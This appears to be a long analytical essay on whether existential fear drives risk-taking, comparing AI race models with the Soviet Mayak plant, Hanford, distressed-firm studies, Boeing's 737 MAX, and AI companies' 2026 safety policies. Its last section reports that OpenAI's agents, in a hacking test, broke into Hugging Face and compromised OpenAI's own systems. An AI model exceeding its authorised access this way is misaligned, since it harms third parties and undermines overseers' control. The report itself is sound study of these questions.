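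The danger is just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project's 75% is a judgement, and Gan uses it as the upper end of a range. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, below the 11.8% at which the calculation breaks down. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so the model should use a higher figure. But in Gan's model, executives who put the danger at 5% would race even if they gained nothing from speed, so we could infer from their racing that they saw little danger, but not whether they feared coming second.

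The models also have to assume that more time makes AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so AI is less safe at the next level. If researchers learned nothing useful during a delay, slowing down would only expose everyone to the existing dangers for longer. In Gan's model, even a rule shared by all companies would then favour speed.

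To tell whether a real company is acting out of fear for its survival, we would therefore need to know both how much its leaders think second place is worth and how dangerous they think haste is. In the two-company example, a leader who thinks second place is worth nothing should hurry if haste adds a 5% risk but hold back if it adds 50%, even if the competitor is hurrying. An executive who believed haste added a 50% risk and hurried anyway would be accepting more danger than the company's expected value could justify, perhaps because winning, or keeping the company alive, mattered more to him than money.

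## The Soviet plutonium programme: risk accepted by a state that feared for its survival

In 1948 the Soviet Union opened Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for its first atomic bomb. Mayak exposed thousands of workers to heavy doses of radiation and contaminated a river that supplied water to dozens of villages. The Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in a German invasion that nearly destroyed it, and its leaders saw the American bomb as a new danger. If fear for survival makes anyone accept extreme risks, it should have made Soviet leaders accept them.

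### How much danger Soviet leaders saw

Soviet physicists had worked on a bomb only on a small scale during the war. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it the state's highest priority, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 2018). Stalin told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us" (*The Soviet Union versus the United States*). After the first Soviet test, in August 1949, he said that if it had come a year or 18 months later, the Americans might have "tested" their bomb on the Soviet Union. The historian Vladislav Zubok concludes that most Soviet ministers and scientists shared Stalin's view that only a Soviet bomb could deter the United States.

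But Holloway doesn't think Stalin expected an attack soon. The Americans were sending their soldiers home, and Stalin thought the next great war would come in 20 or 30 years, after Germany and Japan had recovered. His immediate worry was that the United States would use its atomic monopoly to win concessions. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says Stalin took the bombing of Hiroshima as an attempt to intimidate him, and responded by becoming harder to negotiate with.

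In *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, the historian Sergey Radchenko doubts that Stalin was terrified. He argues that Stalin wanted the bomb as a symbol of great-power status and had little faith in its military value. In November 1945 Stalin told the Polish communist leader that armies decide wars, not atomic bombs. He had also seen a report from his embassy in Tokyo that played down the damage in Hiroshima. However, in *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Romei (2020) points out that the embassy sent no scientists to the city, and suspects that its staff wrote what Stalin wanted to hear.

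Stalin's dismissive remarks are weak evidence, because a leader who doesn't want to look frightened will make them whether or not he is. The resources he committed are better evidence. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in a country ruined by the war. It is hard to believe he thought the bomb was militarily useless, though he could have committed as much to prepare for a war 20 years away.

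The United States had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Soviet leaders knew the arsenal was this small from the spy Klaus Fuchs, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry the weapons, and in a practice attack later that year no crew hit its target. American planners did not think atomic bombing alone would defeat the Soviet Union. But the arsenal grew to 170 bombs in 1949. Soviet leaders therefore had less reason to fear the bombs of 1946 than the consequences of still being behind ten years later. AI executives tend to describe their own danger in the same way.

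### Building and running the plant

Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, first promised a bomb for 1947. Stalin told him to work quickly and crudely, and Kurchatov's team copied the American plutonium design, which it had obtained from Fuchs. Builders started work at Mayak in 1946. The first reactor was running by June 1948. Another plant extracted the first plutonium in February 1949, and by August there was enough for a test.

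According to Russian histories of the plant, leaks forced its managers to shut down the reactor in January 1949. The country had no second load of uranium. Rather than wait for one, the managers had workers pull out tens of thousands of highly radioactive fuel slugs so that the reactor could use them again. Kurchatov reportedly joined in.

Researchers have since followed the health of Mayak's workers for decades. The international limit for workers today is an average of 20 millisieverts a year, which for gamma rays is about 20 milligrays. At Mayak the average was about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* puts the 1951 average at 300 millisieverts, 15 times today's annual limit.

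*Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* (Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues, 2015) covers 25,757 people who started work at Mayak between 1948 and 1982. The table gives their average total dose from sources outside the body.

| Year of starting work | Workers | Average total dose (milligrays) |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–53 | 9,213 | 690 |
| 1954–58 | 4,221 | 349 |
| 1959–63 | 4,378 | 162 |
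| 1964–72 | 3,675 | 88 |
| 1973–82 | 4,270 | 59 |

Sokolnikov and his co-authors estimate that a dose of 1,000 milligrays raises the risk of death from solid cancers other than those of the lung, liver and bone by 12% to 16%. For the average worker who started before 1954, the increase is about 8% to 11%. Inhaled plutonium collects in the lung, liver and bone, so these figures leave out the cancers it is most likely to cause. The estimates are also uncertain, partly because the researchers lost track of almost a quarter of the workers.

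Mayak's managers could see that workers' radiation doses were high, and they kept the plant running. Workers wore film badges that recorded gamma radiation from the start, as *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* notes, and the plant had safety standards from 1948. Managers also saw some of the effects, since at least 43 workers suffered acute radiation sickness over the years, according to *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*. They may not have known how many cancers these doses would cause decades later. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the high exposures to "inadequate knowledge of the radioactive materials", which is a fair explanation for some of the plutonium that workers inhaled. Workers had no breathing protection from 1949 to 1958, and Mayak began to check their bodies for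 plutonium only in the 1960s.

### The Techa river and the 1957 explosion

Mayak also poured radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that people downstream used for drinking, cooking and watering their animals. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the volume at 76 million cubic metres. In 1950 about 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream of the plant, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009). More than 30,000 people lived there at some point between 1950 and 1961 and were exposed to the waste, according to *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023).

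Officials began to restrict use of the water in 1951 and moved about 7,500 people out between 1953 and 1961. By then the villagers had already received most of their radiation. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts.

The race to build a first bomb does not easily explain the dumping, because most of it came after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949 and ended the American monopoly. According to Standring and colleagues, about 98% of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951. Soviet leaders could still have felt threatened, because one successful test did not match 170 American bombs, and Holloway thinks that the Korean War, which began in June 1950, made Stalin expect a major war sooner. But by then they were trying to build up an arsenal, which is a less desperate aim than getting a first bomb.

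In September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak. The explosion released about seven times as much radioactivity as the plant had put into the river. Nine-tenths of it fell near the site, and the wind spread the rest over an area with 270,000 inhabitants. The authorities evacuated about 10,200 of them. By then Stalin had been dead for four years, and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs. The explosion was an accident, but it happened at a plant that had treated waste as a secondary problem from the start.

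### Which of these dangers saved time

Even a small fear of war could justify a great deal of harm. Suppose another war like the last would kill 27 million people, and having the bomb a year earlier would reduce the chance of it by one in a thousand. That would save 27,000 lives on average, roughly the number of people living along the Techa. As with Zuckerberg's $200 billion, nearly any loss looks acceptable when the stake is large enough, so we can't infer from the harm at Mayak how frightened Stalin was.

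This argument only covers harm that actually made the bomb arrive sooner.

| Danger | Did accepting it save time? |
|---|---|
| Handling radioactive fuel in January 1949 | Yes, because uranium was scarce |
| High gamma doses until 1953 | Probably before the 1949 test, since better shielding would have taken time to build. Afterwards it sped up the growth of the arsenal |
| No breathing protection until after 1958 | Very little. Masks are much quicker to make than reactors |
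| Waste in the Techa | Some, because storage takes time to build, but nearly all of the waste came after the first test |
| Failing to warn the villagers promptly | No. A warning would have cost secrecy, not time |

Fear for survival explains the first row well but not the last, because a government in a hurry could still have told people not to drink the water.

Stalin was much more careful about dangers to the state itself. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the country, called the blockade "an act of survival". Yet the Soviets let American and British planes supply the city and did not even jam their radar. In 1949 they accepted defeat rather than risk a war. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues that the American bomb was one reason for this restraint,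 but concedes that there is little direct evidence of what Stalin thought about the bomb during the crisis.

The Soviet state exposed its own people to serious danger while avoiding a war that could have destroyed it. In the race models of the previous section, by contrast, a catastrophe also ruins the company that causes it. An AI company that copied Stalin's behaviour would be careless about harm to the public but would try hard to avoid any accident that could close it.

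### How often states and companies die

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Nobody in a market is responsible for keeping a firm alive, so each firm has to look after itself and copy what works for its competitors. Waltz thought states were in the same position. He assumed that they try to survive, just as economists assume that firms try to make a profit.

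He also noticed that the comparison fails because firms die much more often than states. He named several states and firms, asked which would still exist in 100 years, and bet on the states. One of those states, the Soviet Union, lasted another 12 years. Ford, IBM, Shell and Unilever, from his list of firms, are still in business.

Waltz was right about the averages, though. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) was the first systematic study of how often states die and why. Knowt's study notes on the article give her count as 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, most of them violent. According to the publisher's description of her later book, *State Death*, half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. These figures depend on what counts as a state. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* uses broader criteria and finds 363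 states, many of which disappeared in the nineteenth century.

*The mortality of companies*, a 2015 study by Madeleine Daepp and three co-authors, covered more than 25,000 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of the companies trading at any given time disappeared within the next ten years, and old companies were about as likely to disappear as young ones. If half of all states disappear within about 190 years, companies disappear about 19 times as often.

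That doesn't mean companies have 19 times as much to fear. Many of those companies disappeared because another company bought them, often at a price that pleased the shareholders. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, and its people usually have to live under the new rulers. When Stalin annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, he deported or killed tens of thousands of their citizens. The average yearly danger would be equal if the death of a state were 19 times as bad as the death of a company. For most of the people involved it is far worse than that, especially since bankruptcy law and limited liability protect a company's owners from losing more than they invested.

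Fazal finds that the states at greatest risk were buffer states, which lie between two rivals, whereas the Soviet Union was itself a rival. Violent state death has also become rare since 1945, so Stalin's fear looks exaggerated in hindsight. But he could not have known in 1945 that it would become rare, and the German army had reached the outskirts of Moscow four years earlier.

### What allowed the government to impose so much risk

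Many of the people at risk did not know they were in danger. What had happened at Mayak was not publicly confirmed until the early 1990s. The workers lived in a closed city five to ten kilometres from the plant, and the villagers downstream had even less information.

The government could also force people to take part. Thousands of Gulag prisoners worked on the project's construction sites and in its mines, and the secret police had a representative in every nuclear plant. Scientists told a story that Lavrenti Beria, who ran both the secret police and the project, had a list of who would be shot if the first test failed. Holloway thinks the story is untrue but shows how the scientists saw their situation. Some scientists could refuse to take part, whereas villagers on the Techa had no say in the risk they faced. The physicist Andrei Sakharov turned down the project more than once before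 he joined, and Pyotr Kapitsa resigned from its governing committee after telling Stalin that Beria didn't know any physics.

No one could stop Mayak by taking it to court. The government that ordered the plutonium also controlled the judges, the newspapers and the doctors who examined the workers.

A company has much less of this power. It can keep an unreleased model secret for a while, but its employees can leave and talk about it publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Courts can make the company pay damages, and governments can shut it down. But the public is closer to the position of the villagers when the danger is a catastrophe that could kill people anywhere, because avoiding the company's chatbot wouldn't protect them.

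### Was it fear or dictatorship?

The American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, is a rough check on the Soviet case. The United States was a democracy, but it also feared a rival, and it built Hanford in a great hurry during the Second World War so that Germany would not get the bomb first.

Hanford's workers were much safer than Mayak's. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that external doses were substantially larger at Mayak than at Hanford, and that Mayak workers inhaled far more plutonium on average than Americans in similar jobs. The American programme also worked in fear and haste, so those conditions alone do not produce doses like Mayak's.

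Hanford's neighbours fared much worse than its workers. The historian Kate Brown estimates that Hanford and Mayak each released more than 200 million curies of radioactivity over four decades, more than 70 times what Mayak put into the Techa. In December 1949, the month the worst of the Techa dumping began, Hanford's operators deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret military experiment, which the public did not learn about until 1986. Elections and independent courts did little to protect Hanford's neighbours, because they didn't know they were in danger.

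The comparison can't isolate the effect of dictatorship, because the United States was also far richer and had not been invaded. A poor democracy in the same hurry might have protected its workers badly too. The fall in doses at Mayak after 1953 is just as hard to interpret. Stalin died that March, but the engineers had also gained five years of experience and the most urgent work was over. The disappearance of the American threat probably wasn't the reason, because the American arsenal was still growing quickly.

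Fear of the United States probably explains why a ruined country built Mayak and why it hurried, but it explains much less of the harm. Most of the waste went into the river after the first test, and Hanford's builders, who were also afraid, exposed their workers to much less radiation. Dictatorship and poverty probably account for most of that difference, and secrecy probably accounts for much of the harm both plants did to people living nearby.

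## Boeing's 737 MAX and studies of distressed firms: how threatened companies take risks

Limited liability caps what a company's owners can lose, so they may gamble when their company is in trouble. But there are also good reasons to expect a troubled company to become more cautious. Researchers can compare hundreds of troubled companies, which they can't do with states.

### Why a threatened company might gamble or play safe

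*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the standard argument for why a company in debt might gamble. Suppose a company owes its lenders $80 million, due in a year, and must choose between two projects, one of them risky, with an even chance of success.

| | The company ends up with | Owners get | Lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | $90 million | $10 million | $80 million |
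| Risky project succeeds | $130 million | $50 million | $80 million |
| Risky project fails | $20 million | Nothing | $20 million |
| Risky project on average | $75 million | $25 million | $50 million |

The risky project is worse overall, but the owners prefer it because the lenders bear most of the losses. If the company owed only $20 million, the owners would get $70 million from the safe project and an average of $55 million from the risky one, so they would choose the safe project.

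Limited liability can also shift losses onto strangers. If the failed project injured people who then won $500 million in court, the owners would lose nothing more. The victims and the lenders would divide the remaining $20 million.

Jensen and Meckling argued that a manager who cheats lenders gets a bad reputation and has to pay more for capital later. That prospect restrains him only if he expects the company to need capital again.

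The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people also gamble to avoid losses of their own. They asked 95 people to choose between a sure loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has a larger average loss, 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the sure 3,000. Whether people see an outcome as a loss depends on what they compare it with, so an executive used to being first may see a profitable second place as a loss.

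Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that threatened organisations become rigid. Their leaders consult fewer people, make more of the decisions themselves and fall back on what they already know how to do. This response is safe if the old methods suit the new problem but can be dangerous if they don't.

James March and Zur Shapira suggested in 1992 that the same manager may be bold or cautious, depending on what he is paying attention to. He takes more risk when he is thinking about reaching a target he has missed, but less as failure gets closer if he is thinking about whether the company will survive.

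| Idea | A secure company that misses its target | A company close to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Owners gamble with lenders' money | Little change | More risk |
| People gamble to avoid losses | More risk | More risk |
| Threatened organisations become rigid | Familiar methods | Even more reliance on familiar methods |
| Managers switch between target and survival | More risk | Less risk, if they are thinking about survival |

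### Investment by companies close to bankruptcy

Assaf Eisdorfer tested the gambling theory in 2008 with 40 years of data on American companies. Healthy companies usually invest less when the economy is uncertain, because they benefit from waiting. Distressed companies invested more in uncertain times, and those investments created less value. This is what one would expect if their owners were gambling with lenders' money. But Eisdorfer inferred the risk from when companies invested and did not observe how risky each project was.

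Gilje (2016) measured risk-taking more directly in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* He studied 184 American oil and gas companies, which have to report how much they spend on exploring for new fields and how much on developing known ones. Exploratory wells failed 26.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for development wells. On average, the companies put 32% of their capital spending into exploration and other high-risk projects. In years when a company's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, that share was about a fifth lower, at roughly 25%. It was also about a quarter lower than average in the year before a bankruptcy, though only 16 companies in the sample went bankrupt.

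A company might borrow more because it plans to take fewer risks, so Gilje also studied the energy price collapses of 1998 and 2008. He compared companies that had similar debts before each collapse, some of which were hit harder because they owned a different mix of oil and gas. The estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% for the companies hit harder, and from 4% to 18% for the others. The companies hit harder cut the risky share of their spending by about 24 percentage points relative to the others. This very large drop is strong evidence against the idea that companies generally gamble when they are close to failure.

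The cuts were concentrated in companies with a lot of bank debt, loans due soon, or strict covenants (conditions a borrower must meet to avoid default). None of the covenants restricted exploration, but a company close to breaching one had reason to avoid a bad year, because a breach would give the bank power over it.

This helps to explain why Eisdorfer and Gilje reached different conclusions. Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa's *In the Path of the Storm* (2019) provides further evidence from American industrial companies damaged by hurricanes. Moderately distressed companies shifted towards riskier businesses, partly by closing safe and valuable ones, and an unusually large number of these companies then failed. Highly distressed companies did not do this, because their creditors had gained enough control to stop them. Chen and Duchin still describe the evidence on gambling by distressed companies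 as mixed.

Frontier AI companies have raised much of their money from shareholders, so banks have less power over them than over an oil company. Anthropic's noncancellable contracts for computing power resemble debt, but the suppliers may have little say in what Anthropic does before it misses a payment, unless the contracts contain something like a loan covenant.

### Whether unprofitable airlines have more accidents

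Airlines are a better test than oil companies of whether financial trouble makes companies endanger people, because a dry well loses an oil company money but doesn't usually hurt anyone else.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year matters because an accident can itself reduce profits. She also adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and general safety improvements.

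An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate alone is too imprecise to rule out no effect. But when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, the effect was larger and clearer, so differences in management between airlines can't fully explain the link.

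The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample. In the estimate that compares each of these airlines with its own record, the same rise in margin went with about 19% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that they may have had easier access to money, or that regulators watched them more closely. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) also found that lower profits went with more accidents, using a longer record from after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

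Peter Madsen, a management researcher, found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% by which an airline beat or missed the target, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

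Madsen argues that people take risks to achieve a goal within reach, often without noticing. He doesn't think managers consciously decide to cut safety to reach a target. This partly fits March and Shapira's idea that a manager just short of his target thinks about closing the gap, while one far below it may be thinking about keeping the airline alive. But March and Shapira would not expect the danger to start falling as soon as an airline misses its target. An airline in obvious trouble may also attract more inspectors, which would make it safer whatever its managers were thinking.

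Rose tested for a straight-line relationship, and such a test can't detect a peak in the middle. Madsen thinks this is why earlier studies contradicted each other. Neither study can distinguish an airline that gambled from one that could not afford newer aircraft and more experienced pilots.

Gilje's and Rose's results are compatible. A company that is short of cash drills fewer wells because a dry one wastes money. It may also skimp on maintenance to save cash, because the savings are immediate and the accident may never happen. So financial trouble could make a company take fewer risks with its own money but more with other people's lives. Lenders would probably notice the financial caution sooner than the neglect of safety.

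### How Airbus changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul aircraft with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing's competing aircraft, the 737, dated from the 1960s. Jim McNerney, Boeing's chief executive, wanted to replace it with a completely new design, which would have been ready around the end of the decade.

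Airlines did not want to wait for Boeing to design an all-new aircraft. American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for years, but in 2011 it told Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, that it was about to order from Airbus. On July 20 it announced an order for 460 aircraft, 260 from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing aircraft were to be a version of the 737 with new engines that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing's board approved this version on August 30, and it became the 737 MAX.

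Fitting new engines to the 737 was a reasonable choice, and Airbus had done the same with its own aircraft. It cost much less than developing a new aircraft and let Boeing deliver several years sooner. But the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

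MCAS originally worked only at high speed and relied on two different kinds of measurement. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail about four times as far. This version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly.

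### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

The 737 MAX was easier to sell if pilots of older 737s could switch to it after a short computer-based course, because simulator sessions would have cost airlines money and taken pilots away from flying. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training, or $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150.

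The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee (2020) investigated for 18 months and obtained many of Boeing's internal documents. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees warned that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training, and they proposed presenting it outside the company as part of an existing system. The staff also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds.

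In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed because it understood that MCAS activated only in rare conditions. That November Forkner learned that MCAS also activated at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct the mistake. The FAA's 2017 training report left out MCAS and required only the computer course.

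Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, asked about simulator training for its pilots that year, and Boeing talked it out of it. On October 29, 2018, one of Lion Air's 737 MAXs crashed after a faulty sensor set off MCAS, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated internally that, without a repair, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA and Boeing let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, bringing the death toll to 346.

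The House staff named pressure on production and costs as one of the main causes. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, warned that exhausted workers were making mistakes and asked his superiors to stop production, but they did not. His warning is good evidence of haste, though the factory's mistakes did not make MCAS dangerous.

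### What Boeing admitted and what it disputes

The House report describes "repeated and serious failures" by Boeing and by officials, and blames "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, as quoted in IndustryWeek. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, disagreed, citing an expert review that had found no reason to dismantle the FAA's certification process, according to The Ripon Advance. That review was about the system as a whole, so it does not rule out that Boeing misled the FAA.

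The criminal case gives firmer evidence on that point. The Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring, from about November 2016 to December 2018, to defraud the FAA group that decided on pilot training. In its January 2021 deferred prosecution agreement with the department, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion and accepted that the government's statement of facts was "true and accurate".

But Boeing admitted less than the House staff alleged. The statement of facts concerns what two of its technical pilots hid from the FAA, and the government accepted that senior managers had not helped them. Forkner's lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The victims' families wanted the court to consider a much wider set of facts. Boeing (2024) objected, arguing that in a contested case it could ask the court to dismiss the charge because it had kept to the 2021 agreement.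 The government disagreed, saying Boeing had not set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud (the Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*).

Indonesian investigators also blamed a badly calibrated sensor and errors by Lion Air's mechanics and crew. These failures help explain why that aircraft crashed, but a safe design has to allow for one faulty sensor and a confused crew. In 2022 the judge in the criminal case found that the 346 people would not have died without the conspiracy.

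Boeing agreed to plead guilty in 2024, but the judge rejected the deal. The government then settled for a non-prosecution agreement, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. American Machinist points out that Boeing could still compete for government contracts because it avoided a conviction. A company that a government depends on is therefore partly protected from the consequences of its crimes.

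### What Boeing had to fear

Boeing was in no danger of closing in 2011. It made a profit of $4 billion that year on revenue of about $69 billion, and it had $355 billion in unfilled orders, about five years of work. It also had a large defence business. Between 2013 and early 2019 it spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares, which a company afraid of running out of money would be unlikely to do.

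Boeing's managers did have reason to worry about the longer term. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas fell so far behind that it merged with Boeing in 1997. If Boeing had left the short-haul market to Airbus for a decade, it might never have recovered its position there. But Boeing feared losing the lead rather than liquidation, since Lockheed had survived as a defence company and Boeing could probably have done the same.

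The dates also make it hard to blame everything on fear of Airbus. American's order explains why Boeing hurried to launch the 737 MAX in 2011. By the end of 2016, when Forkner learned how MCAS really worked, Boeing had more than 3,000 orders for the aircraft. It still had to meet a schedule and keep a promise to customers about training. Those are ordinary commercial pressures, and they fit Madsen's finding that airlines have the most accidents when they are close to a target.

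Limited liability doesn't explain much either. Boeing was worth more than $200 billion before the second crash, so it could expect to pay for any harm it caused. The crashes and the grounding of the aircraft cost it roughly $20 billion. Given a potential loss of that size, saving $150 million on the Southwest order was financially worth raising the chance of such a disaster by at most 0.75 percentage points. If avoiding simulator training was worth $1 billion across all its customers, the limit was 5 points. There is no sign that anyone at Boeing made this calculation. The employees who kept MCAS out of the manual probably thought the danger was negligible, and they were judged on whether they avoided simulator training.

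Boeing therefore caused 346 deaths even though its survival was not at stake and, on the evidence of the criminal case, its leaders had not decided to accept the danger. This is a reason not to infer too much from a rushed AI release. An AI company may cut safety tests because it fears closing, or because somebody promised a customer a launch date. Convincing its executives that the company could survive in second place would remove only the first motive.

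The gamble also greatly weakened Boeing's finances. The company lost $11.9 billion in 2020, although the pandemic caused much of that, and borrowed $25 billion in a single bond sale. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts securing it. Boeing's bondholders had little reason to monitor factory work in that much detail. The FAA responded by capping 737 MAX production at 38 a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025, even though Boeing badly needed the income from more deliveries.

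## The pauses and pledges of 2026: whether AI companies gave up speed for safety

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to slow down, whereas a regulator could order Boeing to build fewer aircraft. What AI companies did in 2026 is therefore a fair test of how much speed they will give up for safety. In February, Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise to pause. But in the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

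### Anthropic's old promise and its new one

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model at each level would need. If its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The commitment covered deployment as well as development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and it applied whatever competitors were doing.

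On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the promise to delay depend on competitors. The promise covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic for now defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
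| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Even if every competitor were careful, Anthropic would seldom have a lead that counts as significant, because the leading company changes so often.

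Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep its existing protections against weapons-making and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises that if it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the dangers that competitors create anyway, its board and an outside trust that helps choose the directors must both approve.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a careful company can't make the industry safe by pausing while others continue. It argues that the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments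 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Some safeguards at the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research institute, describes a security standard that could stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, and says that meeting it is "currently not possible".

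These are good reasons to rewrite a policy, but the timing is awkward for Anthropic. It introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, then changed the rule before reaching the levels where it expected the cost to be much higher. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new approach avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But people bind themselves in advance because they expect to be tempted later, and competition was the obvious temptation.

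It also isn't clear that a company would make the world less safe by pausing alone. In Gan's model, a company that slows down by itself still makes a catastrophe less likely, partly because its competitors then slow down somewhat too. Anthropic could reply that real competitors wouldn't slow down.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions of the policy by May 26. Anthropic publishes each change, which is better than changing the rules quietly, but customers and competitors can't rely for long on a promise that the company can rewrite every month or two.

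### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI discovered this on July 20 and shut down the service that ran code for its training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It restored a more limited service fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume.

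A second worry arose within three weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking ability. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI kept many Astra jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure computers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this perhaps the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

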